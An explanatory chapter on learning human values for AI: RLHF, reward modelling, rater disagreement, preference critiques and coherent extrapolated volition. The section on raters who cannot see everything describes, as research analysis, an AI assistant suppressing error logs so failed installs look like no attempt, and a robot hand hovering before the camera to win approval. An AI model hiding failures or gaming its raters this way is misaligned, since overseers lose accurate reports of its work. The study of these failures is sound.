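An observer can infer more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational and its reward estimates approach the truth over time. This viewer keeps choosing other genres occasionally, and chooses the better ones more often. Suppose a long record contains 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries. If $\beta=1$, thrillers are worth $\log(70/20)\approx1.25$ more than comedies, and comedies $\log 2\approx0.69$ more than documentaries. The early experiments distort these shares, but their influence fades as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method's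 reward estimates, but only conjecture the corresponding guarantees for matching the learner's best action and overall policy.

The extra information comes from a stronger assumption about the person. The observer has to know $\beta$, and the learner's remaining lapses must follow the Boltzmann formula. The guarantees also depend on a long record of choices. People choose films often enough to provide one, but most choose a career only a few times.

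## Learning values from comparisons and ratings

When people's actions leave their preferences unclear, developers can ask them what they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by having people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, as Horter and colleagues did, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lang and Forré note in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have all used RLHF or a close variant.

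### From choices to scores

Suppose a developer collects two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$ that asks how to fill in a tax form. The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

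This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta$ folded into the scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In the form that *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gives, it minimises the loss

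$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the other one. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that minimising this loss brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones. If 88 out of 100 raters prefer the same answer, the best gap for that pair is therefore about 2. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing.

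The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the typical design, a small network on top of the last layer of a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The developer then trains the chatbot's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

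Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the chatbot before this training. The KL term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model.

RLHF has all four parts of a value learner. The comparisons are the evidence, the Bradley–Terry formula is the model of the human, the reward model is the estimate, and reinforcement learning maximises the estimated reward. But ordinary RLHF uses a single reward function as if it were correct, whereas Dewey's value learner weighs many candidates. A chatbot trained with RLHF is therefore rewarded for asking what its user wants only if the reward model scores such questions highly.

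Comparisons can reveal more than actions do. Skalse and colleagues proved that if raters compare complete courses of events and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices determine the total reward of each course up to an added constant. For example, a robot could ask the walker about the road past the closed bakery before they had ever taken it.

### Other feedback as choices

The same formula can interpret many other kinds of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, which the person may never have seen listed. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the reward function can score it:

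$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

| What the person does | Options | Robot behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two recordings | The two recordings | The one they chose |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way they could have done it | The way they did it |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
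| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | What it had done so far, followed by standing still |

If the owner of the study switches off the tidying robot as it reaches for a stack of papers, the algorithm infers that standing still was probably better than what the robot was about to do. The robot stops this time, and the algorithm can also lower its estimate of the reward for moving papers.

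A larger set of options makes a choice more informative. Jeon and colleagues describe two paths across a room that end at the same goal. A person's choice between the two shows nothing about how much they value the goal, but demonstrating one of the paths does, because they could have walked somewhere else.

But the algorithm has to guess this larger set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make its inferences worse. Suppose the owner carries a cup around the rug because a chair is blocking the direct path. An algorithm that counts the direct path among the options will conclude that the owner wants to protect the rug. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both options, which may be one reason developers rely on them so heavily.

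### Current practice

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) divides the later training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to follow instructions and use the right format. Preference fine-tuning, which consists mostly of RLHF, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, improves performance on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems.

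*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training with verifiable rewards keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model, so it needs no human feedback. Because people write down the objective themselves, such as passing a set of tests, this stage is not value learning. The written objective can omit things people care about, as Hibbard's did.

Language models also replace human raters in tasks without a definite right answer. Lambert's book covers models that act as judges, the balance between human and AI feedback, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) is one of several recent projects on rubric-based reward models. An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can. But its choices are evidence about human values only to the extent that it already predicts what people would prefer, and any errors in those predictions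 pass into the reward model.

### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables more, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A good assistant would cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that the usual way of fitting reward models can confuse these two motives, which can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

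Their example has three states. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has probability $\varepsilon$ of moving it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay where it is or move on to the goal, which has a reward of $M$ and sends it back to the ordinary state. With $\varepsilon=1/15$ and $M=20$, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

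People who compare short clips of such an agent will probably consider where each clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that raters add up the rewards in a clip and then add $V$, the value of its last state, which measures the future reward they expect from there. The standard reward model assumes that raters count only the rewards inside the clip. Suppose two clips start in the same state $s_0$ and last one step, with one ending in $s_1$ and the other in $s_2$. The rater's choice depends on the left-hand side below, and the reward model explains it with the right-hand side:

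$$\big[r(s_0)+V(s_1)\big]-\big[r(s_0)+V(s_2)\big]\;=\;\big[\hat r(s_0)+\hat r(s_1)\big]-\big[\hat r(s_0)+\hat r(s_2)\big]$$

The starting state cancels on both sides, which leaves $V(s_1)-V(s_2)=\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_2)$. If comparisons like this connect all the states, the learned reward $\hat r$ equals the value function plus a constant, and collecting more comparisons does not change this.

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
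|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Staying in the intermediate state earns 16.8 per step under the learned rewards, while going round the cycle earns 2.1. The trained agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true average reward is −1. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example whenever $M$ is greater than $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is only 1.08 for $\varepsilon=1/15$.

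Like the potential shaping that did no harm in the bakery example, the learned rewards encourage the agent to get closer to something good. But the agent receives the learned reward again at every step, even if it stays put, whereas under potential shaping it gains nothing by staying put and loses the bonus when it leaves.

A much smaller confusion can be enough. Suppose the reward model is correct except for the intermediate state, which it scores at $M/20$, and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. Staying in the intermediate state then earns $M/20$ per step, about five times the average from going round the cycle.

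Something similar happened in practice in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues say this is likely when the agent can rarely return to the states with high reward but can easily return to a promising state that has little reward of its own. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming.

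The theorem about value functions covers comparisons of single steps. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, and a rater who sees a whole game or a complete answer has less to predict about what comes next. The problem may be milder for chatbots, because their raters usually compare complete answers. It could return when raters judge one step of a long task, or one reply in a conversation meant to help somebody over several months.

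Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose fitting two functions to the choices, one for rewards and one for the future that the rater expects. Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater prefers that it walk off to the left, wrongly believing that the grid wraps around and the robot will reappear next to the treasure. An earlier method by Bradley Knox and colleagues scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one. If the robot has a correct map of the grid, that method can fit the rater's choice only by placing a large reward on the left. The two-function method can attribute the choice to the rater's expectations and keep the reward at the treasure.

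Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method can recover the right preferences even if the rater has wrong expectations about what follows a clip. The proof assumes that some reward function expresses what the rater wants, that the rater judges every clip by imagining the same continuation process, and that the starting point of this process makes no difference to its long-run average reward. Someone who thinks that one early mistake would ruin everything afterwards violates the last condition. The proof also assumes that preferences are known between clips of every length, but people will only ever compare a small sample of them.

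### Raters who cannot see everything

Raters can only judge what they believe happened. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such judgements.

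In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, a hidden failure is worse than a visible one by 1, and a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

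| What happened after the drivers were installed | True value | Value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt to install CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The rater gives the last two outcomes the same value because their logs are identical. That value, −2, is the average of −5 and 1, so the rater already assumes a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure. An assistant that logs everything averages 3.5 in both columns. One that hides its failures has a true average of 3.0, but the rater's judgements average 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. RLHF would stop rewarding this only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

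Suspicious raters can also cause problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and raters who see no message tend to assume that the assistant did not try. RLHF then favours producing a long, detailed log, even though the raters would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

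They prove that these are the only two ways RLHF can go wrong in their model if the record is a fixed function of what happened. When RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, that policy differs from any truly best policy the ratings reject in at least one of two ways. Either raters overestimate it more, or it sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate it less. Neither requires an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever looks good.

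An algorithm could correct for this if it knew what raters believe when they see each record. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed on the CUDA example with the numbers above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression in that case. A reward function can therefore assign a huge value to success with suppressed errors and still fit the ratings perfectly.

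If the ratings leave no ambiguity of this kind, small errors about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results about discount factors, but somebody still has to describe the beliefs. Lang and Forré make this easier by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", instead of complete histories. If the model of a rater includes the belief that the hand was holding the ball, the algorithm can attribute the praise to holding the ball rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

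Nobody has a complete list of the features people use. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the rater's own if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the rater's model could produce, and if the ratings still determine its answer. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. A simpler option is to combine a few thorough inspections with many quick ratings, but thorough inspection may not be possible for some work, such as a very long proof or program.

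### Raters who disagree

Most reward models are trained on choices from many people, with no record of who made each choice. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. B has the higher average value, 4 against 0.6. But if all raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by $\log(60/40)\approx0.41$.

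*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooling works this way in general. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average share of wins against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. The paper's example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harm the few who need the money. Voting rules also give people a reason to misreport their preferences, so raters who understood the system could exaggerate to get their way.

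More data would not solve the problem. If the 40% valued B at 1 instead of 10, everyone would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons like these. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but does not appear in the data, including the rater's identity, passing moods and biases.

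The average is a debatable target. Averaging assumes that one person's 10 and another's 1 are on the same scale, which was also a problem for Dewey's formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A voting rule avoids comparing how strongly people hold their preferences, but developers have usually adopted the one implicit in RLHF without choosing it.

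Random mistakes can improve the result. If each rater in the example followed the Bradley–Terry model, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost never pick it. A would then win just 44% of comparisons, and B would come first, because the minority's more consistent choices reflect how much they care.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this helps. They assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with the same $\beta$. They measure a method by its distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

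$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta=5$ this is about 2.5, so in some populations no method can guarantee more than 40% of the best average. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of roughly $\beta$ or more even when the policy can move freely away from the original model. When the policy has to stay close to that model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. It may have no upper limit if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently.

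Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a policy whose answers raters would choose at least half the time over those of any other policy. This also works when preferences are cyclic. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry would give all three answers the same score and predict an even split between any two. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes this inability to represent cyclic preferences as a critical limitation of RLHF. Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

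However, the guarantee by Gölz and colleagues depends on raters being noisy. In the original example, where everybody always picks their favourite, Nash learning also chooses A. Nash learning produces a policy without estimating what anyone values, so it offers little to a system that has to act in situations where nobody has voted.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The model that predicted ranges did so for 13% when each answer was scored by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness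 was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

This method can show developers where raters disagree, even if nobody recorded why. But judging answers by their worst scores assumes that objections deserve priority. That is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but for information about Pell Grants it could give priority to the students who find the information a nuisance.

### Choosing what to ask

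People can answer only so many questions, so it matters which ones a system asks. In active preference learning, the system chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the unknown reward weights $w$. For a question with answer $q$, this is

$$I(w;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The best questions are ones where the system cannot predict the answer, but could if it knew the person's values. A choice between two nearly identical options fails this test, because the person would answer almost at random whatever they valued.

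Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this to robots that have already learned from imperfect demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. A standard algorithm treats the omission as evidence of what the teacher wants, and wastes its first questions correcting the mistake. Merker and colleagues' robot first sorts the features into those the teacher handled consistently, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It discards what it had inferred about the neglected features, which automatically leads it to ask about them. It can also tell the teacher which feature to pay attention to.

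In simulations, this improved the reward by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions, and by up to 31% in one case. In a study with 12 people, both the targeted questions and the explanations led to significantly better results, although the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. With explanations, however, a simulated person who attended only to the neglected feature gave answers that contained nothing about how to weigh it against the others, and performance sometimes peaked and then declined. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the feature.

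Informative questions reduce only the uncertainty that the system's model of the human includes. If raters are judging means as ends, or cannot see a failure, a system that asks better questions will reach the same wrong answer sooner. The method also needs a list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. This partly answers Soares's worry about pointless questions, but their robot still cannot ask about a feature that is missing from the list.

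## Whether people have values of the kind being sought

Asking people better questions about their values helps only if they have answers. Every method described so far assumes that a single reward or utility function could represent what a person values, and that the hard part is finding it. This in turn assumes that people's behaviour reveals their preferences, that those preferences are complete and consistent, and that a system ought to satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues against each part of it.

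### What choices reveal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. An observer who knows what Fred believes can infer that he wants the diamond and that box B would serve him better. As with the walk to the closed café, a value learner goes wrong here only if its model of humans leaves out false beliefs.

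Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope can come to accept deprivation. Suppose a city gives the last place on a training course to whoever would sacrifice more for it. Samira, whose whole family went to university, would give up ten hours a week. Rosa, who left school at twelve, would give up two. A system could measure both preferences perfectly and still give the place to Samira, who has already had more chances. Rosa has no false belief about the course. She may wrongly believe that she isn't entitled to hope for more, but observing her choices would not correct that belief.

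Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep behaviour as evidence but interpret it with a different human model, called resource rationality. In this model, people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, for example by forming habits so that they don't have to plan each action. A decision made after long thought then counts for more than a snap decision. If Nina spends her £300 on impulse but sets up a standing order into savings after a weekend's thought, the standing order is stronger evidence of what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. If so, it works by adding the normative assumption that people get closer to what they want by thinking longer. That assumption is reasonable for Nina but is little help in interpreting Rosa's behaviour, since she may have thought about the course for years.

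### Circles and gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between options whose outcomes may be uncertain, and it has four conditions. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circles. Continuity requires preferences to vary smoothly with probabilities. Independence requires a preference between A and B to stay the same if both come with an equal chance of getting C instead. If all four hold, there is a function $u$ such that

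$$A\succ B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[u(A)]>\mathbb{E}[u(B)]$$

If any of them fails, there is no such function. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of numbers assigned to the toppings can match all three preferences. According to the same article, many experiments have produced such circles, for instance by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. A reward model trained on this person's choices would score all three toppings equally, even though every choice is predictable. It would do the same for a group of raters whose combined preferences form a circle.

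People can also rank the same two options differently depending on how somebody asks, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but demand a higher price to sell their chance at the large one. A value learning system would infer opposite rankings from their choices and their prices.

Inconsistencies like these need not stop a system from helping. Arbital suggests letting the pizza eater choose from all three toppings at once, or finding out which one they enjoy most. The pizza eater also prefers any of the three to a poisoned pizza, so even when some of a person's preferences are circular, much of the rest is still usable.

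Some options cannot be ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding £1,000 to one would decide the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have such gaps. A utility function cannot represent a preferential gap because it must treat the options as equal or rank one higher. A system that maximises it may then steer people towards a country they have never decided to prefer.

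A defender could reply that a rational person would fill these gaps, because gaps leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the would-be emigrant has an offer of £1,000 to stay. They swap it for the chance to emigrate, since they prefer neither option to the other, and then swap that chance for staying without the money. Each trade seemed acceptable, but together they cost £1,000. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that people can avoid such losses if they never accept an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. The emigrant would then refuse the second trade. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require completeness. If they are right, a value learner can't assume that reflection would turn everybody's preferences into a utility function.

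Reward functions are more restrictive still, because they score each step using only the current state and action. Keeping a promise has value because of something that happened earlier, so a reward function can capture that value only if the state includes a record of the promise. A utility function over whole histories doesn't have this problem, but it makes it even harder to rule out degenerate explanations, such as that Nina wants to do exactly what she does.

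### What a system should serve

Even complete and consistent preferences may be the wrong thing to satisfy. People sometimes want things that harm them, want to control how others live, or want others to suffer. Gabriel distinguishes six possible aims for an AI system. The table applies them to Nina, who has told her assistant to make sure she can't spend this month's £300.

| Aim | What the assistant might do | Gabriel's main objections |
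|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give the money away, so that she can't spend it | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose of a request |
| Expressed intentions | Move the money into savings | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and people have none about situations they didn't foresee |
| Revealed preferences | Leave the money within reach, because she usually spends it | People make choices that harm themselves or others, and adapt to deprivation |
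| Informed preferences | Save what she would choose to save if she knew all the facts and reasoned well | Well-informed, rational people can still have harmful ends |
| Interests | Save whatever would make her life go best, even if she would never choose it | Something can be in a person's interest without their being entitled to it |
| Values | Help her save, but refuse to hide the money from the tax authorities | Somebody has to decide which moral beliefs count |

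Inverse reinforcement learning aims mainly at revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough, since people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, meaning what an individual or society believes an agent morally ought to do. Moral principles can combine several of the other aims, for instance by letting people direct the system as they like unless this would harm someone else. They can also cover animals and future generations, whose interests may not show up in a user's choices.

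Gabriel also argues that no record of human behaviour can settle what a system ought to do, because everyone in the record could be mistaken. Designers must still decide whose behaviour to count, including whether to count the behaviour of sociopaths. This is the problem of normative assumptions again, applied to morality rather than to one person's wants.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's definition too vague to put into practice. The paper instead defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, Nina might choose a savings account for its interest rate, which is only a means to more money, but save because she cares about being independent. Researchers can ask people which criteria they used in a particular choice, which is easier than asking them what is morally right.

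### Norms in place of preferences

A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Suppose two people turn down a job at a casino, one because of the night shifts and the other because they think gambling is wrong. They have the same preference, but if the casino offered day shifts, only the one who objected to nights would accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health and beauty, and that a system has to learn these to predict what people would endorse in new situations.

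They propose aligning each AI system with the norms of its role. A tool for a narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The assistant would still learn what its user wants, but it would admit when it doesn't know, and it would refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. It could tell the would-be emigrant about visas, wages and the chances of returning, without trying to influence the decision.

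Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers using RLHF already train models towards a standard for assistants. Raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, not what they want for their own lives. Their choices are therefore evidence about that standard, and calling the result a model of human preferences is misleading.

This is a better description of RLHF, and it gives a sensible answer when the user has no preference to satisfy. But developers still have to infer the norms from people's judgements. A rater who can't see a failure will misjudge helpfulness just as they would misjudge their own preferences, and a reward model for "good assistant" can be as wrong as any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave society to decide what the norms should be, and people disagree about what a good assistant should refuse to do.

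In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that even written norms are inadequate if they are fixed. The argument combines Hume's gap between facts and norms with two other problems. First, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to find. Second, capable AI systems change the world in ways that alter what the words for values mean. Suppose developers train a system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains itself clearly. If it later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decisions, "transparent" could mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and the original training data don't distinguish between these.

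Spizzirri argues that designers could represent plural values by keeping several objectives separate and considering every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, but the system must still pick one of these options. It could weigh the objectives against each other, which assumes the common measure that Berlin denied. It could choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks abandons the claim to be aligned. Or it could ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

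Choosing arbitrarily seems less serious than Spizzirri suggests. If somebody has no preference between two options, neither choice goes against what they want. Choosing for the would-be emigrant is objectionable because the decision should be theirs, but a system can leave a few important decisions to people and choose at random on minor ones. Spizzirri also limits the conclusion to specifications that are no longer open to revision, and accepts that these are often adequate for closely monitored tools. A value learner that keeps gathering evidence is at least partly open to revision, but it usually chooses from a fixed set of candidate functions. If none of them can represent people's values, more evidence won't help.

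### How much consistency is enough

In the discussion of the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah defended the use of utility functions even though people contradict themselves and so may not behave according to one. He argued that someone could in principle rank every sequence of actions an AI might take and find a utility function that makes the best sequence optimal. The simplest assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others. This function describes what the AI should do and need not correspond to anything in people's heads.

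Shah assumed that the sequences could be ranked, but the argument also works under a weaker assumption. If there are finitely many options and preferences don't run in circles, at least one option has nothing better than it, even if many pairs can't be compared. Preferential gaps therefore leave a value learner with several acceptable targets rather than none. Circular preferences are more troublesome because every option in the circle is worse than another, as with the pizza toppings.

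Another participant objected that "best" is a normative word. Anyone ranking the sequences would face difficult judgements, with no standard they could describe for detecting mistakes. Shah agreed that the claim was normative. The reply therefore shows that people's inconsistency does not by itself rule out a suitable utility function, but it does not show that a system would find that function from evidence about people.

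Narrow value learning assumes much less about people's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other when they buy groceries, plan a journey or do mathematics homework. A traveller knows roughly how much extra time a more comfortable train is worth, for example, so a single reward function can represent the traveller's preferences well enough. This is one reason the route preferences in Google Maps were well suited to inverse reinforcement learning. The critics therefore object mostly to ambitious value learning, and to using a reward function from one setting in another.

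### Preferences people would have on reflection

If people's current preferences are mistaken or inconsistent, a system could aim at the ones they would have under better conditions. Yudkowsky calls his proposal for this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A very capable AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on these wishes only where they agree.

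With more knowledge, Fred would ask for box B. Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred wants to kill a man named Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred became more like the person he wishes to be, he would be horrified by this desire, so his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He thinks the AI should be more reluctant to act when any of these is high, especially if acting would bring something about rather than prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's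 lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

The agreement requirement limits what the AI does. If nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and not interfere with toppings. Even so, Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult a target for the first advanced AI.

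The main objection is that no neutral procedure defines what somebody "would want". Yudkowsky accepts that a process could be called extrapolation without being one, such as replacing Fred with a potted plant and reading his wishes from the movement of its leaves. That process is easy to rule out, but the result could also depend on the order in which people consider facts and arguments, as with reflective equilibrium. One participant in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* thought they would obviously hold different values if they had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after. Designers who pick an order are therefore making the kind of value judgement they were supposed to leave to CEV.

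Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. But their wishes about the procedure may also change on reflection, so designers must still decide which version of those wishes to start from. If the results vary too much, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop or ask its programmers rather than guess. This makes the proposal safer, but CEV may give little guidance if reflection makes people disagree more.

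Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason for some optimism about reaching a very good future, even if few possible futures are that good. People might aim for one, just as engineers aimed at flight and made aircraft common, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft. The comparison supports CEV only if people would aim at roughly the same thing after reflection, and nobody knows whether they would.

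### Separate values with separate weights

A less ambitious change is to learn several named values instead of a single score. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of values that matter in some domain, such as efficiency and sustainability in choosing a route. The method first learns what each value means in that domain from experts' judgements about which options serve it better. It then learns from each person's choices how much weight they give each value.

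In their example, a driver can go through a congested city centre or take a motorway route that is slightly slower but uses much less fuel. The scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

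A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient, because the fuel saving makes up for the delay. A driver who gives it three times the weight goes through the city. The choice changes at a ratio of about 2.7, so a single motorway trip shows that the driver's ratio is no higher than that. The weights are meaningful only for the units used, and measuring fuel in different units would change them.

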